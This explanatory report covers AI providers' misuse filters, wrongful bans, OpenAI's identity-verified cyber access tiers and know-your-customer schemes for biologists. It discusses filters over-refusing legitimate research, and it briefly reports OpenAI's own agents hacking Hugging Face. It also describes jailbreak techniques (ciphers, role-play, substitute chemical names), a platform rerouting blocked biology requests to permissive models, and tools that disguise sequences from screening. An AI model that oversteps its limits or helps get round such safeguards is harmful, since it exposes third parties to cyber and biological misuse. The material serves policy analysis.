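The true number could be close to the lower figure. Many of the accounts probably belonged to networks, such as those behind proxy services, whose operators replace a banned account rather than appeal. Honest users have more reason to appeal, so appeals should contain an unusually high share of mistaken bans. But some honest users don't know they can appeal, or they open an account with another provider instead. They also have to log in with the banned account to reach the appeal form. Reviewers can wrongly reject an honest user's appeal too, so even the lower figure isn't a firm minimum for the number of people affected.

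Since late 2025, Anthropic's bans have risen about eightfold and its reversals almost 25-fold. The share of banned accounts that appealed hardly changed, but appeals succeeded three times as often. These totals could mean that Anthropic's automatic systems became less accurate as it banned more accounts, or that its reviewers became better at recognising mistakes.

The ban figures don't show how many of the accounts belonged to researchers. Anthropic lists repeated violations of its usage policy, breaches of its terms and sign-ups from unsupported locations among its reasons for bans. A breakdown by reason would separate scientists mistakenly banned for misuse from those banned only because of where they live.

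Anthropic could estimate its error rate without waiting for appeals by having staff carefully review 1,000 bans chosen at random. If 50 turned out to be wrong, the error rate among all bans would probably be between about 3.6% and 6.4%, with precision of about 95%. Reviewers would still struggle with ambiguous cases like the venom researcher, but customers would learn much more from the result than from the number of successful appeals.

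### What a wrong flag costs

Altered results are the harm from filters that outsiders have measured best. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, reports that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions in tests by Vals AI, an independent company that tests models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that researchers routinely use to compare models, Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. The filters must therefore have blocked at least 37% of the questions.

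The higher score reflects the help a scientist gets from the two models together, and the lower one reflects what a developer gets without setting up the fallback. Neither measures what Fable 5 could do with the blocked questions. Over Vals AI's whole set of tests, the same choice changed the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%, so the average again doesn't show how much the filters affected one field.

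*Claude’s Benchmark Problems* also reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, which tests long pieces of work. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% on tasks where the filters had brought in Opus 4.8. The gap suggests that switching models lowered the pass rate, but the diverted tasks may also have been harder. In Claude Code, the switch appeared in a separate log and not in the text of the answer, so an evaluator who didn't search that log would have credited Fable 5 with some of Opus 4.8's work.

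Data retention rules can also prevent legitimate evaluations, even when no filter is triggered. Anthropic required all Fable 5 users to let it keep their requests and answers for 30 days, partly to investigate attacks and find false positives. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known set of reasoning tests, declined to run its verified evaluation because retention would have exposed its secret questions. A customer who relies on zero data retention to protect patients' records would also have to choose between using the model and keeping that protection.

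No one appears to have counted the other ways that wrong flags and bans set researchers back. A researcher who is wrongly flagged loses time rewording the request, repeating the work on another model or writing an appeal. A wrong flag can also interrupt an automated job that has been running for hours. A ban can stop a study before a deadline. It doesn't necessarily destroy old conversations, since Anthropic lets users of its consumer plans log in and export their data after a ban for violating its usage policy. Counts of appeals and reversals don't show how long people waited.

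Topics that researchers abandon are harder to count, because someone who expects to be blocked or banned may never send the first request. If the filter flags fewer requests, it could therefore have improved, or the people it used to flag could have stopped asking. A survey of researchers would help show which has happened, especially if it included people who had left the service.

Some researchers who are blocked or banned may move to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Nobody can ban them from using such a model, and their data stays private, but they may get worse results and have to pay for hardware. People with harmful aims can use the same models, which weakens the provider's case for strict filters. Evidence on how many researchers move, and how much worse their work is afterwards, would help providers decide where to set a filter's threshold.

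### A safe harbour for researchers

Researchers who test a model's safeguards are especially likely to be banned, because they have to do what an attacker does. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, asks AI companies to protect people who do safety research in good faith and follow reasonable rules for disclosing flaws. A legal safe harbour would protect these researchers from lawsuits, and a technical one from losing their accounts.

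Companies could carry out the technical promise by letting independent bodies, such as universities, vouch for researchers in advance. They could also let researchers appeal account suspensions through a transparent process. Longpre and colleagues considered the companies' own access programmes an inadequate substitute because they reach too few people and leave researchers dependent on the companies they study.

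In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to break a version of Claude protected by its first classifiers. Over a week, 339 participants had more than 300,000 chats with it. Four of them got past all eight levels, using ciphers, role-play and harmless substitutes for the names of dangerous chemicals, and Anthropic paid them a total of $55,000. Judged by content alone, these chats were attacks, but Anthropic's invitation made them legitimate. The invitation covered only one system and eight questions that Anthropic had chosen, so someone who wanted to study a different weakness would have needed separate permission.

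One objection to the safe harbour is that attackers would claim it too. Anyone can describe a request as safety research, and some attackers could produce credentials. The extortionist who boasted of bug bounties might have had payment records to support that claim.

How serious false claims to be a researcher are depends on what the provider grants in response. Suppose 1,000 suspended users say they are researchers, and 100 of them are attackers. If the claim alone restores an account, all 100 attackers return. If it leads to a review that rejects 90% of attackers and 5% of researchers, ten attackers return and 45 researchers stay locked out. Accounts can stay suspended during the review, so attackers gain nothing while they wait. Universities could vouch for researchers in advance to spare them the interruption, but the provider would then depend on the universities to check carefully and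 to report people who abuse their trust.

Judging researchers by their conduct, as security companies often do, works better for some subjects than for others. A researcher can use invented records to show that a model reveals private data, then report the flaw without harming anyone. But someone who obtains working instructions for a pathogen still has them after reporting the flaw. For research that could produce such instructions, a provider could protect the account from a ban while its filters continue to block the most dangerous answers.

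A safe harbour of this sort would have done little for biologists who still had their accounts but whose requests Fable 5's filters blocked. They needed an exemption from the filters, such as the one Anthropic now offers to life scientists it has verified.

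## OpenAI's identity checks for security researchers

OpenAI offers security researchers an exemption from some of its filters if they prove who they are. Security requests are often dual-use. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone who wants to repair a program or someone who wants to break into it.

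Legitimate use and misuse can look alike well past the first question. In December 2025, the developers of React, a popular toolkit for building websites, disclosed a flaw that let outsiders run commands on other people's servers. A defender may want a working attack on such a flaw, called an exploit, to check that a repair has closed it. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows that the response to a request for this exploit depended on the customer's access. With ordinary access, GPT-5.5 refused or the system flagged the chat. For a verified defender, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on. It still refused to try the exploit on a live website, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive version, built a tool for doing so.

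A model that refused to write any exploits would slow down legitimate security testers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have faced high refusal rates across frontier models.

### From organisation checks to Daybreak

OpenAI's identity checks began in April 2025 as a general measure against misuse of its API. An organisation that wanted access to the most advanced models needed someone to show a government ID from a supported country, and each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025), some organisations might not qualify. The 90-day limit made it harder for one person to open many verified accounts, which matters for preventing distillation as well as hacking.

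OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, together with GPT-5.3-Codex, then its most capable model for security work. Individuals could verify their identity online, companies could apply for their teams, and researchers who needed still more permissive models could ask to join an invitation-only programme. According to Willison (2026), in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, individuals verify themselves with a photo of a government ID, which the identity company Persona processes.

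OpenAI also offered the check to people its filters had flagged. According to a notice quoted in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, users OpenAI had moved to another model could get GPT-5.3-Codex back by verifying their identity.

In April, OpenAI added GPT-5.4-Cyber to the scheme. The model refuses fewer requests and can examine compiled software without its source code, as analysts do with suspected malware. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that the scheme would expand to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May, and in August OpenAI reorganised the scheme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

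### What the tiers check and unlock

The rules have changed several times since August. In late 2026 they looked like this:

| Access | Who may apply | What OpenAI checks | What approval unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No application needed | Nothing specific to security work | Code review and patching, with the usual safeguards |
| Blue, individual | Adults with a paid plan | Government ID, hardware key, intended use | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some older models |
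| Blue, organisation | Companies and other organisations | Business records, declared use, OpenAI's own suitability review | The same |
| Red | Organisations only, with rare exceptions | Separate approval, stronger verification, single sign-on | GPT-5.6 Cyber, and fewer refusals on the newest general models |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Red organisations | A further approval and, by default, a list of permitted network addresses for API use | OpenAI's most restricted cyber model |

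The hardware key is a small device that holds a secret and uses it to sign the owner in. The secret can't leave the device, so someone who tricks the owner into typing a password on a fake website still can't sign in. OpenAI first gave individual members until 1 September to register a key, then moved the deadline to 1 October.

OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a business check for organisations through Persona, after which OpenAI decides which tier suits the applicant. The organisation's administrators then choose which employees or projects may use that tier. Passing the identity check alone does not guarantee access to either tier.

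The two tiers differ far more than their names suggest. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports results from an internal test of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several flaws into one attack.

| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Red | 57.3% |
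| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Red | 95.0% |

Blue made almost no difference in this test because it removes only the filters around the model, and the model's own training still leads it to refuse. Blue may still be useful for malware analysis and code review, which OpenAI recommends it for and the test leaves out. Most defenders would need a comparable figure for that ordinary work to judge the tier, but OpenAI hasn't published one.

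The 95% doesn't measure correct decisions either. One of OpenAI's sample requests asks for a tool that bypasses the password prompts on a Mac and decrypts the browser's cookies, which can let someone into the owner's accounts. GPT-5.6-Cyber complied and the other three refused. An authorised tester may need such a tool, but a thief with access to Red would get it just as readily.

### What OpenAI still watches

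Approved customers get fewer refusals, but OpenAI still scans their traffic for signs of attacks and may block a request, send it to another model or suspend access. Members promise to test only systems they own or have permission to test. Organisations also agree by contract not to share or sell access, to report suspected misuse and to pay for certain third-party claims if someone breaks the terms.

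According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, if a customer attaches a separate identifier to each of its users, OpenAI may suspend only the user whose traffic looks suspicious, after warnings and a human review. Without identifiers, it may suspend the whole organisation, including people who did nothing suspicious. If an analyst studying a virus triggered a suspension at a 200-person firm that doesn't use identifiers, and it lasted the full seven days OpenAI mentions, the firm would lose 1,400 person-days of access instead of seven. The firm can ask OpenAI to restore access earlier, but OpenAI doesn't say how soon it will answer.

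Milder measures can also affect work unrelated to security. When an account has sent many requests that look risky, OpenAI may temporarily run extra checks on all of that account's requests to some models, including those that have nothing to do with hacking or biology. The company says a notice about these checks doesn't mean it has found a violation.

### Why zero data retention is a problem here

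Daybreak approval doesn't include zero data retention, which OpenAI warned in April it might limit for its most permissive models. If OpenAI stores nothing, its filters can check each exchange as it happens but can't check a week of exchanges together. OpenAI was especially concerned about customers who reach its models through another company's platform, where it knows less about the user and the purpose.

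A customer might ask which web addresses belong to a company, which software runs on them, how a known flaw in that software works, and then how to keep a program running after a restart. Each is a normal question for a system administrator, but together, in this order, they look like the stages of a break-in.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a compromise called Private Safety Processing. The customer keeps its requests and the model's answers on its own infrastructure, or OpenAI stores them encrypted with a key that only the customer holds. Automated systems look for patterns across the requests and answers and report the type and severity of suspected misuse to OpenAI, whose staff do not see the text. Customers with zero data retention now generally have to use this system to access GPT-6 Cyber through the API.

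The arrangement protects confidential work, but it makes mistakes harder to correct. The four requests above could just as easily come from a tester whom the company hired to break in. OpenAI's reviewers would see only an alert, so the tester would have to hand over the conversation, and perhaps the contract, to show that the work was authorized. A tester who has promised the client secrecy may not be allowed to do that.

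Anthropic was initially stricter. Its 30-day retention rule for Fable 5 also applied to business customers of Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Anthropic later announced an alternative in which companies with zero data retention keep the records on their own servers or with certain cloud providers.

### What an identity check proves

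OpenAI wrote in May that wider access requires more confidence about who is using the model, which systems they are targeting and whether they have permission. A passport helps confirm who the user is, but it can't show that the user owns the website in the React example or that the owner agreed to a test.

A provider could check some of this directly. Companies that issue security certificates for websites ask applicants to prove they control the address, for instance by placing a code there. An AI provider could ask for the same proof before its model attacks a live site. A hired tester would need the client's help to provide it, and that help would be evidence of permission. The check would be slow for a team that tests hundreds of systems, but most defensive work, such as reviewing one's own code, wouldn't need it.

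Knowing a customer's name still helps deter misuse by people who have something to lose, because OpenAI and the police can hold them responsible. It also makes bans last longer, because a banned person can't return just by registering a new email address. OpenAI's current rules let each person verify only one account or organisation.

Neither benefit depends on knowing what the customer intends today. The extortionist who boasted of bug bounties might have passed an identity check, and a researcher with a clean history can turn to crime after approval. OpenAI acknowledges in its application form that the checks won't prevent all misuse.

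The check proves even less once someone else uses the account. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, made this objection when organisation verification began. She told IT Brew, in *OpenAI’s API verification for orgs a ‘first step,’ say analysts*, that criminals get into a machine that is already logged in and "just hijack the credential". She wanted companies to examine behaviour as well.

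Hardware keys address part of Litan's objection because they protect against stolen passwords, but an owner can still lend or sell the key along with the account. Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* notes that a thief may also take over a session after the owner has signed in, unless the owner has to use the key for every request. That requirement would stop automated jobs from running unattended. The list of permitted network addresses for GPT-6 Cyber helps more against a stolen API key, because the thief also has to connect from inside the customer's network.

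Identity checks don't stop a model from going further than the user asked, so even an honest user can cause a break-in. OpenAI's own agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI was still investigating how it happened when it launched the Daybreak tiers. At the launch, it warned that reduced safeguards carry risks from misaligned models as well as from misuse, and it encouraged customers to have a separate automatic review of risky actions.

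An identity check also changes how likely a user flagged later is to be an attacker. Suppose 10,000 people want access, 100 of them attackers. The check keeps out 80 attackers who won't show their faces and 1,000 honest people who lack an accepted document or don't want to hand one over. Attackers' share of those admitted falls from 1% to about 0.2%, but the check excludes more than 12 honest people for every attacker.

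The classifier from the earlier example catches 90% of misusers and wrongly flags 0.1% of legitimate accounts. Without the identity check, it would flag 90 attackers and about ten honest users, a precision of 90%. Among verified users, it would flag 18 attackers and about nine honest users, a precision of 67%. The better the identity check works, the more reason OpenAI has to review a flag closely before suspending a verified user. However, an attacker with a permissive model can do more damage, so a brief pause during the review may still be justified.

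### Objective rules and OpenAI's own judgement

OpenAI wants access to depend on clear criteria, such as verified identity, and to automate the checks over time. It argued in April that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". A small hospital or a volunteer who maintains free software may need protection as much as a bank does, but may have no contact at OpenAI to ask for access. Automatic checks can also handle thousands of applicants.

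Anthropic took a different approach with its Mythos model, which it introduced through a controlled programme called Project Glasswing a week before OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, according to SecureWorld's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program* (2026). A controlled group is easier to supervise, and its members are less likely to be impostors than applicants to Anthropic's ordinary programme for security research, which fraudsters had exploited. But this approach favours organisations the provider already knows.

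OpenAI has since moved closer to choosing its users. Its current guide to Daybreak lists the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security ecosystem among the grounds for a decision, and two reviewers could judge that differently. Red and GPT-6 Cyber each need a further approval. The change came as the models grew more dangerous. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra, released in September, as the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

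There is a good case for more careful selection at that level, because one bad admission could do great harm. Keeping the reasons for a failure secret is harder to defend. OpenAI's support staff can't overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind it, so an applicant can't tell whether a rule, a judgement or a software fault caused it.

OpenAI says on its troubleshooting page that it removed some individual Blue members' access after correcting a technical issue in its verification process. It apologised for the error and asked them to apply again under the current rules, without guaranteeing approval.

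### Users who say OpenAI flagged them wrongly

Matthew Berman, who makes videos about AI, said in July 2026 that OpenAI had wrongly flagged him. In October, a developer reported being banned after reverse-engineering his own television. Both reports come from the users themselves. If the developer's report is accurate, an ID would have helped little, since it would not have shown that he owned the television, which is what made the work legitimate.

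Other complaints concern work with no obvious connection to hacking. *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a forum post from August, describes a warning received during what the poster called normal software development. It lists login systems, backups and data exports among the features that developers routinely build. The warning did not identify the request or the rule involved. *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email* makes the same complaint and expresses fear of a suspension. Without a reason, honest developers have to guess what to avoid, but a detailed warning would also help attackers rephrase their requests.

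In February, a user wrote in *Ask HN* (2026) that OpenAI had silently moved him from GPT-5.3-Codex to the older GPT-5.2, and that it happened again after he had verified his identity. He posted a log that shows GPT-5.2 answered, which supports his claim about the switch but not his guess that a security check caused it.

Such posts can't show how often OpenAI makes mistakes. People who feel wronged are more likely to write, readers can't see what they asked the model to do, and a real attacker could post the same complaint. The posts are believable mainly because OpenAI itself says its systems may flag legitimate security research.

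OpenAI does not appear to have published how many people applied for trusted access, how many it rejected, how long they waited or how many members it wrongly restricted. The "thousands" of individuals and "hundreds" of teams it mentioned in April were targets. It says only that the identity check may be quick and that the rest of the wait depends on its review. A useful report would give rejections by reason and country, and the false-positive rate per verified user, which would show whether people who submit a passport are wrongly flagged less often.

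### Who is left out

Blue is normally the highest level of access that independent researchers can get, and it doesn't reduce refusals on OpenAI's newer models. Its members get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but the usual safeguards apply on Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, and both GPT-6.2 models. OpenAI said before Astra's release that it would open advanced security work to Blue members after an initial group of testers, and it says it is still working on this. Until then, independent researchers have to use the older models if they want fewer refusals.

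Small firms that sell security tests face a different obstacle. OpenAI lets customers use Daybreak only for internal work, so companies that want to serve clients with it have to join a separate partner programme, whose members include Accenture, IBM and Cisco. A business without its own access can buy a partner's product to defend itself, but that doesn't help a two-person firm that competes with the partner.

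The individual route also excludes some people with steady jobs. It requires security settings that OpenAI doesn't offer on employer-managed accounts, so a company's security analyst has to either use a personal account or persuade the company to apply. Everyone on this route has to pay for a subscription and a hardware key. Anyone who loses all their keys and recovery codes may lose the account permanently.

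Adult students can take part if they have a passport or another accepted document, but a student card doesn't count as proof. People under 18 can't take part. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, the company also rejects expired documents, scans and digital ID cards, including government-issued digital licences. A forum user called ryanlldridge said he had submitted a screen capture instead of a photo of the physical card, and the system then told him that verification was no longer available to his organisation. *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, written in August 2025, reports that Persona accepted its author's documents but OpenAI still denied him access.

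Researchers in countries where OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak can't qualify, however good their work is. Much of the software they examine is also used in supported countries, so the flaws they miss or find late affect users there too. The rule keeps out attackers in unsupported countries who obey it, but others can try to buy or steal a verified account from someone abroad. An honest researcher who did the same would be breaking OpenAI's terms.

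## Know-your-customer schemes for biologists

Proposals for checking biologists rely on the institutions that employ and supervise them. A security tester can show a letter of permission from the owner of the system under test, but nobody can give a virologist equivalent permission because a dangerous virus threatens people who have no part in the research.

### Why content is a poor guide in biology

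In biology, a whole research project can be dual-use, not just a single question. One grant application described in Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report proposed to find the genes that let orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and mpox, shut down one of the body's defences. The researchers planned to delete such a gene and confirm that the virus became weaker in mice. The result would help someone who wants a weakened virus, perhaps for a vaccine, but it would also show someone else which gene to keep or strengthen.

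Specialised AI tools that design proteins add another difficulty because screening software can miss their designs. The software compares a protein's sequence, written as a string of letters, with those of known pathogens and toxins, a method called homology search. Suppose a toxin has 200 letters and the software flags anything that matches at least half of them. It would flag a natural variant that matches 170 but miss a redesigned protein that matches only 60, though the redesigned protein may fold into the same shape and do the same damage. A lower threshold would catch it, but would also flag many harmless proteins.

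*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) describes an organisation that has already built a tool to disguise sequences in this way, to test the screening used by companies that make DNA to order. Predicting what a protein does would be better than comparing the letters of its sequence, but *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) concludes that no current method can reliably predict toxicity or the ability to cause disease.

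Most biology raises no concern about misuse. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark that tests which biology questions a model refuses, sorts the questions into three sets. Models should answer the largest set for everyone and refuse the most dangerous set to nearly everyone. Who is asking should matter only for the set in between.

### The three tiers of Know Your Scientist

Feldman and colleagues want providers to assess whether a user can be trusted, because providers often can't tell whether an output is dangerous. Their scheme covers hosted tools that design proteins or genomes. They accept that much of the public has legitimate uses for general chatbots, so applying the scheme to Claude or GPT would extend it beyond its original purpose.

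In Tier I, researchers apply through their university, hospital, government laboratory or company. The institution confirms who they are, what their job is and why they need the tool. The provider keeps a list of institutions whose confirmation it accepts. For riskier tools, it sets stricter requirements for institutions, which might include a biosafety committee to review hazardous experiments or a good record of compliance. People on government sanctions lists or with convictions under biological weapons laws can't get access at all.

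This tier keeps out strangers and impostors, but it doesn't stop a scientist with a real job and bad intentions, and a hostile government can set up an institution to vouch for its own people.

Tier II screens outputs for similarity to known pathogens and for hazardous functions. If a flagged output doesn't fit the user's declared purpose, the provider may freeze it until someone reviews it. Feldman and colleagues give the example of a researcher developing an influenza vaccine who generates sequences that resemble viral proteins. The reviewer lets the work continue because the sequences fit the declared purpose. A user who claimed to be analysing mitochondria would face a closer investigation for the same sequences.

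An attacker who declares vaccine research, as in the example, will get the same clearance as a real vaccine developer, so the review mostly catches people whose work doesn't match their declared purpose. Its usefulness also depends on how broad that purpose is. "Virology" would justify almost anything, while "a vaccine against one strain of influenza" would get an honest researcher flagged for looking into another strain. The screening also relies on the same imperfect methods as before, so a sufficiently novel design may never reach a reviewer.

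Tier III looks for patterns over weeks or months. If the mitochondria researcher generates one viral sequence, a reviewer may reasonably dismiss it, but one every week for three months is harder to explain. A person has to review the case before the provider suspends anyone. Feldman and colleagues admit that slow, careful misuse would still be hard to detect.

The paper reports no trial of the scheme and no error rates. Its case rests on analogies with banks, which check customers and monitor transactions, and with the US Federal Select Agent Program, which governs access to dangerous pathogens and toxins. In that programme, federal law defines the regulated agents and bars certain people from access, the government carries out security risk assessments, and registered institutions control day-to-day access. The programme is good evidence that laboratories can run such a system, but weaker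 evidence that they would notice misuse of an AI tool, because designs, unlike vials, can be emailed out of the building.

Feldman and colleagues also expect little inconvenience for researchers, who already need approval for grants and experiments. That seems plausible for a single application, but the scheme leaves review times and appeals to each provider. It would include a shared list of people and institutions that have lost access, which could spread mistakes, as shared records of suspected distillers could. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026), a proposal for government control of sensitive data, would guarantee researchers a fast decision and an appeal to a neutral arbiter, protections that are at least as necessary for a shared exclusion list.

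### Where the proposals disagree

Carter and Butchello wrote their framework for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. It calls for stricter checks on users when a tool is riskier or when they receive more of it. Someone who downloads a whole model can remove its safeguards and pass it on, while someone who uses it through an API leaves records and can lose access later.

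| Risk level and example | Who may use it through an API | Who may have the full model |
|---|---|---|
| 1: predicts whether proteins interact | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2: general model of proteins or genomes, not tested in the laboratory | Anyone | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 3: designs gene-therapy viruses that evade immunity | Identifiable, legitimate users | The same, with a reason |
| 4: trained on dangerous pathogens and tested with new experiments | The same, with a reason | The same, with a specific project |

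The lightest check may require only an email address and an affiliation. Users who need a reason for access also have to show ID or take a call, and give some evidence that they belong to the scientific community, such as publications. For a specific project, the developer might check a grant or speak to a colleague who knows the plans. Some of the experts Carter and Butchello interviewed thought monitoring the number and pattern of queries would also help, and the framework suggests additional verification for high-volume users. This is milder than blocking them, but it still gives the most active researchers the most paperwork.

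Wybitul's proposal would require ID checks and biosafety certificates for certain answers rather than for access to the model. The same model would explain basic biology to anyone but discuss viral surface proteins only with certificate holders. It would refuse ambiguous requests by default. If a provider asks for verification only where it would otherwise refuse, no honest user is worse off. But the proposal also covers questions that models now answer freely, and honest users who ask those would be worse off.

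Wybitul estimates that even a crude system that required verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. Like the filters' average error rates, this figure is an average across all users, and the share might be close to 100% for a virologist.

Proposals disagree most sharply over who should vouch for a user. Feldman and colleagues want an institution to sponsor each user, and they treat a refusal to sponsor someone as a further sign of risk. Carter and Butchello warn that measures of legitimacy already favour people at rich, established institutions and disadvantage others, particularly those in the Global South. They would have the developer or hosting platform weigh the evidence itself and accept a reasonable explanation from someone who lacks the usual credentials. Wybitul relies on identity services and certifying authorities, and suggests manual approval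 where a country offers no suitable certificate.

Feldman and colleagues probably treat a university's refusal to sponsor someone as stronger evidence than it is. Suppose a university has 500 approved scientists and an outsider asks it for sponsorship. If the outsider misuses the tool, the university's reputation suffers, and after repeated trouble all 500 could lose their access. If the project succeeds, most of the benefit goes to the outsider, so a cautious administrator would refuse even someone who was almost certainly honest.

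None of the three proposals settles who is legally liable. Feldman and colleagues would punish users and careless institutions by withdrawing access, and they present their scheme as a way for providers to reduce their own exposure. Carter and Butchello rely on licence agreements and report that organisations worry about legal liability. Wybitul's ID checks leave a record that investigators could trace to an individual.

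Carter and Butchello's framework draws on more practical experience than the other two. It is based on six interviews with people who had run or considered such schemes, 15 further interviews and a workshop. These sources help show what the checks cost and which users struggle with them, but not whether the checks stop anyone dangerous.

### How OpenAI admits biologists

In practice, OpenAI has come closest to the institutional approach. It acknowledges in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims. Vetted organisations can now apply for fewer restrictions on its general models, or for access to GPT-Rosalind, a family of models built for the life sciences.

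OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced the first of these models in April for business customers in the United States. Early customers included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna. Eligible organisations worldwide have been able to apply since September. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a separate route, opened in May, for US government partners and vetted developers working on defences against biological threats.

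GPT-Rosalind has two tiers, Discovery and Research. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, the Discovery tier covers everyday work such as analysing data and planning experiments. The Research tier covers frontier biology and includes the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research, which only a limited set of approved organisations can use. Moving from Discovery to Research requires another review.

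The application form for the preview, OpenAI's *Request access*, asked for research with clear public benefit, strong governance and tight control over who could log in. The person who applied also had to pass a government ID check. The terms for the general models are more specific. In OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, an organisation attests that it has:

- a way to report misconduct, such as an anonymous channel;
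- controls against misuse by its own staff, such as regular access reviews and, where appropriate, background checks;
- a named person who monitors use of the programme.

The organisation must also report suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours. If someone uses its credentials in breach of the terms and this harms a third party, the organisation must cover OpenAI's resulting costs. OpenAI can suspend access at its sole discretion and without a refund.

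Under these terms, a customer that vouches for its staff may have to pay if an employee goes rogue, whereas Feldman and colleagues relied on reputation and loss of access. This gives the customer a strong reason to check its staff, but also a reason to keep quiet about a problem that might never come to light, although failing to report one would itself break the contract. An attestation is only a promise, and although OpenAI can ask for documents, it doesn't appear to have published how often it does so or, as with its security scheme, how many applicants it rejects.

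A scheme designed around corporate contracts suited university laboratories poorly. In October, OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* introduced sponsored access for eligible laboratories, which the help page limits to US universities. The head of the laboratory applies, and approval covers only that laboratory. The plan excludes the API, so a group that wants to run thousands of automated analyses through the API needs separate approval under another route.

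### The five biology cases at Anthropic

Anthropic's September report is the best available test of what distinguishes worrying biologists from ordinary ones, because it describes five real investigations.

| Research | Signs apart from the biology | What the biology filter did |
|---|---|---|
| Making chikungunya virus spread better and evade immunity | Military institute, platform that disguised its users' location | Blocked the requests |
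| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Unsupported region, anonymous email address | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
| Orthopoxvirus genes that disable immune defences | Reseller's relay, proxies shared with banned accounts | Allowed the work |
| Venom toxins | Unsupported region, state-supported programme | Let most of it through |
| Redesigned toxins, including a part of a bacterial toxin | Unsupported region, deliberately vague progress reports | Let most of it through |

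Most of the signs in the middle column concern how the researchers reached Claude, not what they meant to do with it. Anthropic wrote, "We do not assert that they intended harm." It described them as working scientists and withheld their names, countries and institutions to protect them, so outsiders can't check its judgement. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* overstates the evidence, since the filter fully blocked only the chikungunya requests.

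Evasion is also a weak sign of danger. Any scientist in an unsupported country has to evade the restrictions to use Claude, and most of the research that Anthropic found in its 30-day search was ordinary civilian science. The military institute and the vague progress reports are stronger signs, but armies also fund vaccine research, and a scientist may have to keep the details of a national project confidential.

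Context did help persuade Anthropic to investigate the chikungunya case further, because the application seemed to come from civilians but the work was to take place at a military institute. Anthropic found a platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, through US servers and a service with zero data retention. After Anthropic banned the accounts in May, the operator returned within days. The platform's developer then changed the software to send sensitive biology requests to other companies' more permissive models, and added a test that failed if such a request reached Claude.

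The filter protected Claude but did not necessarily stop the research. The bird flu researcher at least got much less help. Anthropic judged that its weaker models had given mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design. But Opus 5, one of its strongest models, drafted the whole orthopoxvirus application in about an hour because the stated aim was to weaken the virus.

Institutional vouching may not have done better. The bird flu researcher worked in a credible institution, and both toxin projects belonged to national programmes, so their employers would presumably have confirmed every detail. Anthropic cites the Soviet programme Biopreparat, which employed thousands of researchers on biological weapons, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work. Those who believed this could have signed an honest statement of purpose. Vouching works only if the provider has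 good reason to trust the institution as well as the scientist.

Anthropic concluded that filters should guard the most dangerous content and that verified users should get the rest through trusted access. Its *Expanding support for scientists* reports that the company has enrolled the first participants in a programme for life scientists, which it is developing with the US government.

### Three applicants

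Three honest users might want help with the surface proteins of a tick-borne virus: a virologist at a US university who studies how the virus enters human cells, the same virologist a month after leaving the job, and a self-taught biologist developing a cheap test for it.

| Scheme | University virologist | After leaving | Self-taught biologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feldman and colleagues | University vouches | Needs a sponsor | Needs a sponsor |
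| Carter and Butchello, riskiest tools through an API | Admitted | Probably admitted, on publications | Perhaps, with a good explanation |
| Wybitul | Admitted with a certificate | Admitted while the certificate is valid | Refused without a certificate |
| OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind | Can apply through the laboratory or university | Loses access | Can't apply as an individual |

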